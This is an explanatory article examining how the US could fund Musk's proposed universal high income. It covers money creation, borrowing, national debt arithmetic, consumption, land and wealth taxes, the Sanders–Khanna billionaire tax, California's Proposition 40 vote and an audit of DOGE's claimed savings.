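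Businesses sold much more without investing much more, probably because they had time to spare. The average business outside farming had fewer than two customers an hour, and a mill owner who used to wait for customers could grind more grain. This is encouraging for Musk, because an economy full of idle workers and underused robots could respond the same way, but it would not if chips and electricity were already in full use.

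Other programs raised some prices more. Egger and colleagues note that payments in the Philippines raised the prices of protein-rich foods by 5 to 7 percent, and that payments in Mexico had small effects on prices except in remote villages.

The Kenyan money came from foreign donors and amounted to less than 0.1 percent of the national economy, so the central bank had no reason to react, and traders could bring in goods from elsewhere. In a program for the whole United States, the only outside goods would be imports.

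The Kenyan households also knew that the payments would stop, which matters most for land. Villagers' guesses about what their land would sell for rose by 9 to 14 percent, far more than any price in the shops, but the increase was not statistically significant. Land rents did not change significantly either. The price of a plot reflects the rent its owner expects to collect for decades, and a single payment of $1,000 does little to change that. If Congress promised every tenant $50,000 a year for life, buyers could bid up land as soon as the bill passed, before any checks arrived or robots built any houses.

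## Where the money for the checks would come from

The US government could pay for universal checks with new money, borrowing or taxes. Musk didn't choose among them in his April post, but his later remarks mostly suggest new money. In July 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes asked him whether higher taxes on capital should fund a universal income, and he answered that the Treasury should "issue people checks", according to The Economist's transcript.

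She later asked whether Musk should pay more tax to support such programs. He said that he had already paid more tax than any human ever had and would probably pay "many trillions" in the end, which he was fine with. He then predicted that taxation would become "somewhat irrelevant." He did not propose a new tax on AI companies' profits or on anything else. His fortune briefly passed $1 trillion in June, The Economist noted, and that amount would cover payments of $50,000 a year to every adult for only 27 days.

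### From an act of Congress to a bank account

The Constitution forbids the Treasury to spend money without an appropriation, a law that allows spending for a stated purpose, so the Treasury cannot simply start mailing people money, as Barrington points out. For the first pandemic checks, Congress passed a law in March 2020 that set the amount and the income limits. The Internal Revenue Service used tax returns to work out who qualified, and another Treasury office sent the payments. The first deposits arrived about two weeks after the law passed.

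The Treasury keeps its money in an account at the Federal Reserve, where banks also have accounts. When the Treasury pays Ana $1,200, the Federal Reserve moves $1,200 from the Treasury's account to her bank's, and her bank adds $1,200 to her balance. These steps are the same however the government funds the check, but the way the Treasury refills its account differs.

In March 2025, Musk complained that government computers "just send money out of nothing" (Fortune, 2025). He now recommends payments that reasonably fit that description, though ordinary federal payments do not.

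Congress would also have to decide how long the appropriation lasts. Many programs need a new one every year, and *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026) gives December 11 as the next deadline for funding the government. Social Security has a permanent appropriation, so retirees kept receiving their pensions during the 43-day government shutdown of late 2025, while many families waited for their November food stamps. People who lived on a universal high income would need a permanent appropriation too.

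### New money

Congress can tell the Treasury to send checks, but under current law, funding them with new money would require the Federal Reserve's help. The Federal Reserve may not buy bonds directly from the Treasury or let it overdraw its account, so the Treasury would first have to sell $13.5 trillion of bonds to banks and investors to fund a year of $50,000 checks. The Federal Reserve would then buy the bonds from them with newly created money. The banks and investors would have their money back, and the public would have an extra $13.5 trillion in the bank.

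The Federal Reserve did something similar during the pandemic, when it increased its holdings of government bonds from about $2.5 trillion to $5 trillion. But it chose to do that, and no law lets the president order it to. With inflation above its 2 percent target, the Fed would probably refuse to buy bonds for Musk's checks and might raise interest rates to offset their effect on inflation. Congress could change the law to force the Fed to buy the bonds, but investors might then conclude that nobody was controlling inflation any longer.

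Creating new money would also cost the government. The Treasury would owe interest on the bonds, but the Federal Reserve would receive it and return its profits to the Treasury. However, the Federal Reserve also pays interest on the money that banks keep with it, and those balances would grow by $13.5 trillion. At an interest rate of 4 percent, that would cost $540 billion a year, and the cost would disappear only if rates fell to zero. The government would in effect be borrowing overnight from banks instead of for years from investors.

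If output did not keep up, anyone holding dollars would pay for the checks through higher prices. At the 51 percent inflation estimated earlier for the first year of $50,000 checks, $10,000 in a bank account would buy what $6,600 buys now.

Savers would bear a cost even if prices stayed flat. Suppose robots raised output by 20 percent. Without new money, prices would fall by a sixth, and $10,000 would buy what $12,000 buys today. If the government created enough money to keep prices stable, savers would miss that gain and the people who got checks would receive it. This seems a mild way to pay for the checks, and most people with small savings would gain more from them than they lost.

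### Ellen Brown's case for money without debt

Ellen Brown, who writes about public banking, argues in an article for the news site ScheerPost that the Treasury should bypass the Federal Reserve and issue the money for a universal high income itself, without selling bonds.

Brown argues that when a bank lends $100, it creates that $100, but the borrower owes $110 with interest. She concludes that someone always has to borrow more to cover the missing $10, so total debt keeps growing until borrowers go bankrupt. If machines replace workers, fewer people earn the wages to repay these loans or to buy what the machines make. She therefore argues that the public needs money that isn't created as debt.

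The first part of this argument is weak. A bank spends much of the interest it collects on salaries, rent and dividends. If it pays a clerk $10 and she spends it at the borrower's shop, he can use the same $10 to pay interest again. Brown's point about wages is stronger. If people lost their incomes faster than prices fell, businesses would struggle to sell what their machines produced, and checks would help.

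Brown's main precedents are the paper money of the American colonies and the "greenbacks" Abraham Lincoln's government printed during the Civil War. Greenbacks paid no interest and helped fund the war, but the Union raised much more by selling bonds. Prices in the North also rose by about 75 percent. Brown acknowledges that the colonies tended to print too much, but she expects an automated economy to have too little money for all the goods.

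She is right that the Constitution allows government money, but it gives the power to Congress rather than the Treasury. A law still in force limits greenbacks to $300 million, or about $1.10 per adult, though Congress could raise the limit.

Debt-free money might still cost the government interest. People would deposit their checks, and their banks would end up with the same extra $13.5 trillion at the Federal Reserve. With so much idle cash, banks would lend to each other for almost nothing unless the Federal Reserve paid them interest to leave it there. The government could avoid that expense by letting short-term interest rates fall to zero, which would be risky if prices were rising, or by making banks hold the money without interest. The second option is a tax on banks, which would probably pass some of it on to depositors. In a deep deflation, with interest rates already at zero, Brown's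 plan would work much like ordinary bond buying by the Federal Reserve.

Widerquist's argument for using taxes to hold back spending applies to Brown's plan as well as Musk's, because Widerquist thinks "we cannot rely on" a boom in output every year. In his view, the government taxes people because the economy can produce only so much, even if the government can always create the dollars.

Suppose every adult got $12,000 in new money and spent all of it, adding $3.2 trillion to spending. If output grew 4.3 percent, the economy could supply about $1.3 trillion more, and taxes would have to reduce spending by the other $1.9 trillion. Widerquist wants the richest 1, 10 or 20 percent to pay more. But rich people save a lot of their income, and a tax that comes out of their savings does little to reduce spending. If each dollar of tax cut their spending by 50 cents, the government would have to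 collect $3.8 trillion, more than the checks would cost.

### Whether borrowing would bankrupt the government

If investors kept the bonds, the checks would add to the national debt but not to the money supply.

Sanjeev Sanyal warned that a universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it." The US government already borrows heavily. It spent $7.4 trillion and collected $5.4 trillion in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* (Ma, 2026). Net interest was $1.05 trillion, or 19% of revenue. Rainey reports that the deficit in October, the first month of the new fiscal year, was $409 billion, $125 billion more than a year earlier.

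Total federal debt was $40.46 trillion on October 23, according to EconoTimes' *US federal debt reaches $40.46 trillion, Treasury figures show* (2026). That includes money the government owes itself, such as its debt to the Social Security trust fund. The government owed outside investors about $31 trillion this spring, roughly the size of the economy, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Budgeting on Borrowed Time*. The Government Accountability Office projects that debt to outside investors will reach 123 percent of the economy by 2036, not counting any universal checks (Ballasy, 2026).

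Borrowing to pay for $50,000 checks would raise the annual deficit from $2 trillion to $15.5 trillion, half of GDP. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds is now above 5 percent. At 5 percent, each year's checks would add $675 billion to annual interest costs. If the government also borrowed to pay that interest, after seven years it would owe $5.5 trillion a year in interest on the checks alone, more than its total revenue in fiscal 2026.

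The real cost would be higher, because the government would have to offer higher interest rates to attract so many lenders. American households save only about $1 trillion a year. Future taxpayers would pay much of the bill, but anyone who needed a loan in the meantime would also pay more, including home buyers and companies that build data centers and robot factories. Borrowing for the checks could therefore delay the output boom that is supposed to make them affordable.

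Sanyal's warning is still too strong if he means that the United States would be unable to pay its debts. It borrows in dollars, and the Federal Reserve can create dollars to buy its bonds. Ma (2026) points out in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is '1,000% going to go bankrupt'* that both facts make an outright default less likely. The government could always pay its lenders, though perhaps in dollars that bought much less. Ecuador, which uses the US dollar but cannot create it, could become unable to pay its debts.

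"Any government" is also too strong, because the result depends on the size of the check and who pays for it. The poverty-line payment that Widerquist and Rossbach studied has a net cost of $784 billion, which taxes could cover. Borrowing for $12,000 checks would raise the deficit to $5.2 trillion, or 17 percent of GDP, every year. That is a larger share than in 2020, at the height of pandemic relief. Sanyal is right about a high income paid for by borrowing in today's economy. Musk would answer that he means a much larger economy, but he hasn't explained how the government would pay for the checks until the economy grows that much.

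### Could AI and robots solve the national debt?

Musk himself told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the Stripe co-founder John Collison in February 2026 that "we are 1,000% going to go bankrupt as a country" unless AI and robots arrive in time. He said he had hoped DOGE's spending cuts would give the technology more time, Ma reports.

In late 2025, Musk said the deflation he expects would make interest rates "go to zero" and the debt "a smaller problem than it is" (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*).

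The Trump administration is also counting on growth and AI to improve federal finances, according to EconoTimes' *US debt tops $40 trillion as interest costs strain federal budget* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." That is unlikely at current deficits. The fiscal 2026 deficit added about 6.4 percent to the debt held by outside investors, so GDP in dollars has to grow faster than that for the debt to shrink relative to the economy. Real growth of 3 percent with inflation of 3 percent would fall just short.

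Deflation makes this harder, because debts are fixed in dollars. If prices and wages fall by half, a government that owes $31 trillion still owes $31 trillion, but it has to collect that money from people who earn half as many dollars.

The table starts with GDP and debt at $31 trillion each. It assumes that robots double output in ten years and that the government borrows to pay interest but otherwise balances its budget. The 3.5 percent interest rate is the average the government paid on its debt in fiscal 2026.

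| Yearly change in prices | Interest rate | GDP after ten years | Debt after ten years | Debt as a share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2% | 3.5% | $76 trillion | $44 trillion | 58% |
| −5% | 3.5% | $37 trillion | $44 trillion | 118% |
| −5% | 0% | $37 trillion | $31 trillion | 84% |
| −7% | 0% | $30 trillion | $31 trillion | 103% |

Musk is right that zero interest rates would help a lot. They would also help quickly, because more than $10 trillion of the debt comes due within a year and the Treasury could refinance it at the lower rate. But the debt shrinks much more relative to the economy with ordinary 2 percent inflation, even at 3.5 percent interest. If prices fall 7 percent a year, the debt ends up slightly larger relative to the economy than at the start, even with zero interest and twice the output.

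The quantity equation implies that if robots double output while the money supply and velocity stay the same, prices halve and GDP in dollars doesn't change. Musk forecasts that output will grow faster than the money supply. If he is right, robots would help with the debt mainly by lowering interest rates.

Deflation would also strain the budget through Social Security. Pensions rise with consumer prices but do not fall with them, so pension spending would hold steady while wages and the tax revenue from wages fell.

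Paying for the checks with newly created money could reduce the burden of existing debt. If the new money kept prices from falling while output doubled, GDP in dollars would also double, and the existing debt would be half as large relative to GDP. This is a better argument for Musk's plan than deflation is, but he would have to give up his forecast of falling prices to use it.

### What happens to taxes when wages shrink

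To pay the gross cost of $50,000 checks through taxes, the government would have to collect $18.9 trillion a year, or 61 percent of GDP, including the revenue it already collects. Much of that would go back to taxpayers as their own checks.

About three-quarters of federal tax revenue now comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). From October 2025 through May 2026, the government collected $3,655 billion, including $2,506 billion in income and payroll taxes that employers mostly withheld from paychecks, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026). Corporate income tax brought in $210 billion, 30 percent less than a year earlier. Much of that drop is probably due to a 2025 law that lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment, which companies building data centers buy in large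 amounts.

Suppose an unmarried worker earns $60,000. She and her employer pay about $14,200 a year in federal payroll and income taxes. If her employer replaces her with software that costs $20,000 a year, the employer's profit rises by about $44,600, and a 21 percent corporate tax takes $9,400 of that. The Treasury then collects nearly $5,000 less a year, not counting any tax the software company pays, and has one more person to support. If competitors buy the same software and cut their prices, the extra profit and the tax on it disappear.

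If taxes on labor fell by half, the government would lose about $2 trillion a year, as much as the fiscal 2026 deficit. Taxes on profits would recover some of that revenue. Brown suggests that a universal high income would replenish the tax base by replacing lost wages. The government could tax the checks, but that would recover only part of what it paid out.

### Taxing consumption, capital, land and computing

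Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood want the government to rely more on taxing what people buy. (Korinek serves unpaid on an advisory council to the AI company Anthropic.) The rich would pay when they spent their profits, wherever the profits came from. A company that reinvested its profits in new factories would owe nothing on them.

Americans consume about $21 trillion of goods and services a year. A 15 percent sales tax on all of it would roughly pay for $12,000 checks. Someone who spent $20,000 a year before tax would pay $3,000 and receive $12,000. Someone who spent $80,000 would break even, and anyone who spent more would pay more than they received. A flat sales tax usually takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, but equal checks would leave the poor better off overall.

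The rate for $50,000 checks would be about 64 percent. Both rates would have to be higher in practice, because most countries exempt things like rent and medical care. A sales tax would also raise prices when it began. But it would limit spending more reliably than a tax that rich people could pay out of savings, which is useful if the aim is Widerquist's.

For the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on robots and computing power for now. They compare taxing computing power with taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would accept a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies often measure use, provided that only consumers paid it. If a bakery paid the tax on its AI system, it would raise the price of bread, a café would then charge more for sandwiches, and the cost could build up at each step.

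Economists do not agree on how to tax capital. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) recommends taxing traditional capital, such as ordinary machines, and subsidizing AI. In its model, the government wants to help manual workers but cannot tell how able each worker is. If it taxes programmers heavily, some will work fewer hours and earn as little as a cook. AI reduces programmers' pay relative to cooks', so a programmer has to work more hours to match a cook's income and gains less by cutting back. The government can then redistribute more without discouraging as much work. This result depends on AI competing mainly with office workers, and would be much less convincing once robots could do manual jobs such as cooking.

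In a commentary for Fortune (2026), the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, opposes any special tax on AI. It argues that general taxes already raise money from AI, citing Loudoun County, Virginia, where property tax from data centers helped the county lower residents' taxes in 2025. This is a good argument against a separate tax on each new technology, but a wealthy county with an unusual number of data centers is weak evidence that existing taxes could support the whole country.

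Land is one of the few things a government can tax without getting less of it. Korinek and Lockwood would tax it along with other sources of economic rent, which is income above what it takes to get someone to supply something. Their other examples include radio spectrum, data that nobody can copy and monopoly profits in AI. A land tax would also recover some of the check money that landlords collected through higher rents. But a land tax alone would not fund a high income. If American land were worth $30 trillion and earned 5 percent a year, taxing all of those earnings would raise $1.5 trillion, less than half the cost of $12,000 checks.

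*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) supports consumption taxes during the transition, while labor's share of income is falling, but warns that they too may not work after AI has fully transformed the economy. Korinek and Lockwood describe a scenario in which AI systems run companies and put nearly all the earnings into more power plants and data centers. Output would rise sharply, but the companies would pay few wages, report little taxable profit and sell little to people, so ordinary taxes would miss most of it.

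At that point, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the resources the AI systems accumulate. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) treats the choice of tax rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. A high tax pays for larger checks now but leaves the AI systems less to grow with, so there is less to tax later. The best rate depends on how patient people are. People who need a check for this month's rent can't wait long, which is a reason to start with a higher rate even if a lower one would eventually pay for more.

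## Ro Khanna, Bernie Sanders and the tax on billionaires

Ro Khanna, whose congressional district covers part of Silicon Valley, replied to Musk's post the day it appeared. He asked whether Musk was "willing to pay a modest trillionaire and billionaire tax" to fund checks for working families, Common Dreams reports. He suggested starting with the $3,000 checks that he and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had proposed in March. Sanders soon asked Musk how he would fund the income while refusing to support a 5 percent tax on his $817 billion fortune, according to BeInCrypto's *Bernie Sanders Questions Elon Musk on Universal High Income* (2026). In December 2025, after Musk told Ray Dalio that nobody would need to save money, Sanders had challenged Musk to explain how such a future would come about.

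Musk does not seem to have answered any of these questions directly. In June he threatened to sue Khanna, who he said "should be in prison," but Common Dreams reports that they were arguing about DOGE's cuts to foreign aid. He came closest to answering in a July interview with The Economist, in which he was relaxed about eventually paying "many trillions" in tax but proposed no new tax.

Musk's older remarks were less relaxed. In November 2021 he wrote, "Want me to sell more stock, Bernie?" (Fortune, 2021). Fox Business' *Elon Musk calls himself a 'maker,' slamming politicians like Bernie Sanders* quotes him arguing that employees who own shares in Tesla and SpaceX gain when he does, and that politicians like Sanders only take.

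### What the bill would do

The $3,000 checks come from the *Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate on March 2. The bill would impose an annual 5 percent tax on the net worth of people and trusts worth more than $1 billion. A married couple would count as one taxpayer, and the threshold would rise with inflation.

Once a person's wealth passes $1 billion, the bill taxes all of it, although BeInCrypto describes it as a tax on wealth above $1 billion. Someone with $1.001 billion would owe $50 million and end up with $951 million, less than someone with $999 million, who would owe nothing. In *How Much Revenue Would Senator Sanders’ Wealth Tax Proposal Really Raise?*, a Tax Foundation analysis, Watson and Durante expect people near the line to keep their reported wealth just below it. Congress could fix this by taxing only the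 part above $1 billion, but that would reduce revenue by about 11 percent.

Sanders and Khanna describe the one-time checks as $3,000 for each person in a household making $150,000 or less, so a family of four would get $12,000. The bill as introduced is less generous to single people. It reuses the law behind the $1,400 pandemic checks of 2021, changing the amount and the dates but not the income limits. Under those limits, a single person's payment starts to shrink at $75,000 and disappears at $80,000. A nurse who lives alone and earns $100,000 would qualify under the sponsors' description but get nothing under the bill.

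### Paying for the $3,000 checks

The revenue estimate comes from a letter by two economists at the University of California, Berkeley, Saez and Zucman (2026), which Sanders published with the bill. They counted 938 American billionaires, worth $8.189 trillion on January 1. A 5 percent tax on that wealth would raise $409 billion a year, which they reduced by a tenth for evasion, to $368.5 billion. Ten years at that rate would bring in $3.7 trillion. They reached $4.4 trillion by assuming that billionaires' wealth would grow as fast as the economy even with the tax, at about 4 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.

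The checks would cost $959 billion, according to the sponsors' summary of the bill, so they would use up more than two and a half years of revenue. Sanders and Khanna (2026) reconcile the two numbers by setting the checks against the whole decade's revenue. They would also spend:

- $1.1 trillion to reverse cuts to Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act
- $856 billion on affordable housing
- $700 billion on child care
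- $300 billion on home health care
- $290 billion on dental, vision and hearing care under Medicare
- $152 billion on teachers' pay

With the checks, that adds up to $4.36 trillion, almost exactly what Saez and Zucman expect the tax to raise, so nothing would be left for a second round of checks.

The government would also have to borrow the money for the first round of checks. The bill dates those checks to 2026, but the tax applies only from the calendar year after the bill becomes law. If Congress had passed the bill in 2026, billionaires would have owed the first tax on what they held at the end of 2027 and paid it in 2028. The summary leaves out the interest on about two years of borrowing.

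The $959 billion estimate may be too high. It would pay for 320 million checks, enough for about 93 percent of the population, but Gioino (2026), in *Taxing all 938 billionaires at 100%*, estimates that roughly 74 percent would qualify. Checks for that share would cost about $760 billion. The 2021 checks, which had the same income limits, cost about $400 billion, and scaling that cost up from $1,400 to $3,000 per check gives roughly $860 billion. Even $760 billion is about twice what the tax would raise in its first year.

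### What Musk would owe, and what everyone could get

Sanders and Khanna calculated that Musk, then worth $833 billion, would owe $42 billion. The amount changes with share prices, and Sanders has also put it at $39 billion. Musk's fortune reached $1.2 trillion on June 12, when SpaceX went public, according to PolitiFact (2026). Five percent of that is $60 billion, or $222 for each American adult.

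The whole tax could fund a small permanent income if Congress dropped the bill's other programs. The size of that income would depend on how much wealth billionaires hid or moved out of reach. Saez and Zucman assume 10 percent and consider that achievable because the Internal Revenue Service could audit about a thousand taxpayers very carefully. The bill would require the agency to audit at least half of them every year and would give it 1 percent of the revenue for enforcement, or nearly $4 million per billionaire.

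Watson and Durante think 10 percent is far too low. They assume that each percentage point of tax shrinks reported wealth by about 8 percent, so a 5 percent tax would shrink it by a third. Elizabeth Warren's 2020 presidential campaign used the same assumption for its own wealth tax. They also cite the tax scholar Kyle Pomerleau, whose lower estimate allows for stronger reactions and for the ways rich people already avoid tax.

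| Estimate | Revenue over ten years | Average per year | Yearly payment per adult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saez and Zucman | $4.4 trillion | $440 billion | $1,630 |
| Watson and Durante | $3.3 trillion | $330 billion | $1,220 |
| Pomerleau | $2.3 trillion | $230 billion | $850 |

No country has tried a 5 percent wealth tax, so nobody can be very confident about these estimates. Watson and Durante report that Spain has the highest rate among rich countries, at 3.5 percent, but its wealth tax raises only about 0.2 percent of GDP. Switzerland's raises 1.2 percent, the share Saez and Zucman expect from the American tax, but it applies to far more people. Pomerleau's figure seems at least as plausible as Saez and Zucman's. Even on their figure, the tax would pay for only about 3 percent of a $50,000 check.

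### Musk's point about the debt

In 2023, Musk wrote that taxing every American billionaire at 100 percent "barely makes a dent in the national debt," and that the government would eventually have to tax everyone. Taking all $8.2 trillion of billionaires' wealth would pay off about a fifth of the $40 trillion debt, which is more than Musk suggested, but the government could do it only once. It would probably get much less than $8.2 trillion because share prices would collapse if it tried to sell that much stock.

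Gioino points out that Sanders wants the money for checks and social programs, not to pay off the debt. $4.4 trillion over a decade is a lot for those purposes. This is a fair reply, but Musk's point is a serious problem for Musk's own proposal. Even if the government took everything American billionaires own and got full price for it, it could pay every adult $50,000 a year for only about seven months. The money for a high income in today's economy would have to come from a much larger group of taxpayers or, if the government created it, from everyone who holds dollars.

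### Shares that nobody has sold

Most billionaires' wealth is in shares, and a founder can be very rich on paper but have little cash. Someone who owns a fifth of a startup valued at $10 billion would owe $100 million a year, perhaps while earning a salary of $200,000. The investor Mark Cuban raised this objection in August while arguing with Khanna about a similar tax on the California ballot. He called such founders "cash poor, stock rich" (Hong, 2026, *‘Only idiot startup founders stay in Cali’*).

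Khanna replied that the government could lend founders the money to pay the tax and take their shares as security. After about ten years, a founder would either repay the loan or hand over the shares, and would owe nothing more if the company had failed. Cuban called this "insane" because the government would be lending founders money to hand straight back, and might end up owning part of their companies. Khanna answered that 72 percent of billionaires' wealth is in publicly traded stock, which they can sell.

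Khanna's loans might work for a one-time tax like California's. Under an annual tax, a founder who pledged 5 percent of his remaining shares each year would have pledged 40 percent of his original stake after a decade. Investors would probably object to that, but Khanna might not, since Sanders's separate bill for an AI wealth fund is also based on public ownership of shares.

Valuing a private company is also difficult. The bill would let the Treasury set rules similar to those for the estate tax. For something hard to value, an owner could take its last known value and add the average gain on similar assets, though not two years in a row. Khanna argues that the government already values billionaires' property when they die, and that families pay property tax on a house whether or not they sell it. Valuing every private company each year would be more work than doing it once, when the owner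 dies, but with fewer than a thousand taxpayers it does not seem impossible.

Neither problem would help Musk much. Tesla and SpaceX are both public, so anyone can look up what his shares are worth, and he sold billions of dollars of Tesla stock in 2021. He would lose control of his companies but still live comfortably. Angelo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ billionaire tax would soak about 900 people*, reports Saez and Zucman's calculation that Musk would have had $363 billion instead of about $745 billion if he had paid the tax every year since he became a billionaire in 2012. He would still have been one of the richest people in the world, but with about half as many shares.

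That calculation assumes that his companies would have grown just as fast. Watson and Durante doubt that in general, because a 5 percent tax on an investment that earns 5 percent takes the entire return. But Saez and Zucman find that the fortunes of the richest few hundred Americans grew 6.5 percent a year after inflation from 1982 to 2025, and American billionaires' total wealth grew 22 percent in 2025 alone.

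### Leaving the country, and the Constitution

A billionaire can avoid a state tax by moving to another state, but an American who moves abroad still owes federal taxes unless he gives up his citizenship. If he did, the bill would tax his wealth at 60 percent that year instead of 5 percent. Saez and Zucman therefore expect very few to leave.

The tax starts in the calendar year after the bill becomes law, so someone who renounced his citizenship before that year began would escape the 60 percent charge. He would still owe the existing exit tax on his unrealized gains. The bill would also tax foreign billionaires on their American property. The estate tax rules it borrows count shares in American companies as American property, so Musk could give up his US citizenship and still owe 5 percent a year on his Tesla and SpaceX shares.

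Critics often cite France. Joe Bishop-Henchman of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation said that France gave up its broad wealth tax in 2018 because it was too hard to run and 60,000 millionaires had left, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sanders, Khanna Unveil $4.4 Trillion Tax Increase*. But France generally does not tax its citizens once they live abroad, so its experience is more relevant to a California tax than to a federal one.

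Bishop-Henchman also called the tax unconstitutional, which may be the hardest objection to overcome. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, but not taxes on wealth. If the Supreme Court considered a wealth tax direct, the tax could not work, because a state with 2 percent of the population would have to supply 2 percent of the revenue even if no billionaires lived there.

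Supporters of wealth taxes argue that "direct" originally meant little more than taxes on land and on each person. In 1796 the Court upheld a federal tax on carriages, which were property, without requiring Congress to divide it among the states by population. But in 1895 it struck down a tax on income from property as a direct tax, which is why the country needed the Sixteenth Amendment. In a 2024 case about taxing foreign companies' undistributed profits, the Court expressly declined to decide about taxes on wealth. The present justices would probably rule against Sanders's tax. If the government had already mailed out the $959 billion that the tax was supposed to fund, it would be left with that debt.

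### California's vote

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of the state's roughly 250 billionaires, payable over five years. A health care workers' union sponsored it in response to federal cuts to California's health care funding. Boll, Saez and Zucman estimated that the tax could raise about $100 billion. Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care and none to universal checks.

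California voters rejected Proposition 40, the tax on billionaires. With about 60 percent of the votes counted, 55.6 percent were against it, according to Backus (2026), in *California Prop 40 results*. Voters also passed Proposition 42, a measure billionaires had put on the ballot, which creates a new obstacle to wealth taxes in the state, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*.

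Opponents of the tax outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million to the group that led the opposition. Spending on that scale makes financial sense, since someone with $10 billion would have owed $500 million.

The tax divided Democrats, which probably contributed to the result along with money. Khanna and Sanders campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it even after the union offered to lower the rate to 2 percent, arguing that a tax in one state would drive entrepreneurs out, according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes*. He proposed a national minimum tax on billionaires' incomes, including the loans they live on. Khanna says this would raise about $100 billion, one forty-fourth as much as his own bill.

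Newsom had some evidence for his worry. Hong reports that six billionaires gave up their California residency before the measure's January 1 deadline, and Angelo names Brin and his fellow Google founder Larry Page among those who announced they were leaving. Six out of 250 is not many, but Page alone would have owed about $13 billion. Khanna points out that California attracted more venture capital in early 2026 than all other states combined. We can't conclude much from this, because the tax was not yet law and investors were investing heavily in the state's AI companies.

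The vote suggests that taxing billionaires is not an easy way to pay for checks. If a tax on 250 people loses in a state as Democratic as California, a similar one will have trouble in the Senate. But the vote is weaker evidence about a federal tax whose proceeds go straight to voters. Californians had reason to fear losing taxpayers to Texas, where Musk already lives, but those taxpayers would still owe a federal tax there. Both the union and Khanna have promised to try again in 2028.

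### Would it matter if Musk said yes?

Khanna's question mostly tests whether Musk is willing to pay. His $60 billion would fund payments of $50,000 a year to every adult for only about a day and a half, and his refusal would have no bearing on whether universal checks are a good idea. The $3,000 payment is also a weak first step toward a universal high income, because it would be made once, only to people below an income limit, and regardless of whether they had lost a job to AI.

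Sanders's question about funding is a good test of the proposal. Musk argues that nobody has to give anything up, because machines will produce enough for everyone. Until they do, some people would have to buy less so that those receiving checks could buy more, and he has not said who. A billionaire tax would reduce the amount of money the government had to borrow or create, but it would do little to hold down prices, because billionaires would pay it out of savings rather than by buying less.

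The tax would be more useful in the economy Musk predicts. If AI moved income from workers to the owners of machines, payroll tax receipts would fall and wealth tax receipts would rise. If billionaire wealth grew tenfold, Sanders's tax would raise $3.7 trillion a year with 10 percent evasion, enough for checks of about $13,600. Checks of $50,000 would require $300 trillion in billionaire wealth. That is nearly a year's output for an economy ten times the size of today's, whereas American billionaires' wealth now equals about a quarter of a year's output.

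## The contrast with Musk's cuts at DOGE

A year before Musk called for federal checks, he was trying to shrink the federal budget. He spent four months in the White House leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created by executive order in January 2025. DOGE continued without him until July 4, 2026.

### What DOGE claimed to save

During the 2024 campaign, Musk said he could cut $2 trillion, about as much as the government commits in a year to all its contracts, grants and leases, including warships and Medicaid. By January 2025 he was calling $2 trillion the best case, and he complained that federal checks never bounce because "they've got the infinite money computer," as Fortune (2025) reported. In February, he and Trump told Sean Hannity of Fox News that they wanted to take "a trillion dollars out of the deficit," according to B2BLocal. The target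 later fell to $150 billion, according to Daily Kos' *This annual government report proves that DOGE is useless*.

DOGE eventually claimed $215 billion in savings and itemized about half of that, $110 billion, on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. Federal spending still rose, from $6.8 trillion in fiscal 2024 to $7 trillion in 2025 and $7.4 trillion in 2026. Spending on pensions, health care and interest grows every year unless Congress acts, so the total might have risen more without DOGE. But even if all the claimed savings were real, they came to about 3 percent of one year's budget.

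Many of DOGE's claimed savings are doubtful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checked DOGE's itemized list in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026). DOGE said it calculated savings as the most a contract could cost minus what the agency had already committed. If an agency could spend up to $10 million on a contract and canceled it after committing $4 million, DOGE would claim $6 million in savings, even if the agency had never planned to spend the full $10 million. GAO found that DOGE had followed even this generous method for only 27.5 percent of its claimed contract savings.

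About $27 billion of the savings DOGE claimed came from contracts that agencies had not terminated. The list includes $1.7 billion for a military health contract that DOGE itself had agreed to leave alone. The Air Force cut another contract by $28 million, then gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract to finish the work. DOGE also failed to count some savings, such as the roughly $50 million that the health department recovered from an expired contract.

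GAO could not work out how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of the dollars it claimed to have saved on grants ($47.3 billion of $49.2 billion). That percentage is the audit's best-known number, and Barrington mistakenly describes it as the share of grants whose savings GAO could not verify. The share of grants was 85 percent (13,553 of 15,887). GAO did not conclude that those savings were false, only that nobody outside DOGE could check them, and DOGE did not answer GAO's questions.

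Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who had requested the audit, called DOGE slapdash and deceptive (Freking, 2026, *DOGE seems to have hallucinated government savings*). In December 2025, Musk called it "somewhat successful" and claimed to have stopped as much as $200 billion a year in "zombie payments" (Barrow, 2025, *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only ‘somewhat successful’*). A saving of that size should be visible in the budget totals, but it is hard to find there.

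### Who lost support

DOGE had no power to cut pensions, unemployment benefits or food stamps, because laws set those payments. Congress cut Medicaid and food stamps in July 2025, in a bill that Musk had criticized because it "increases the budget deficit," as Fortune (2025) reported.

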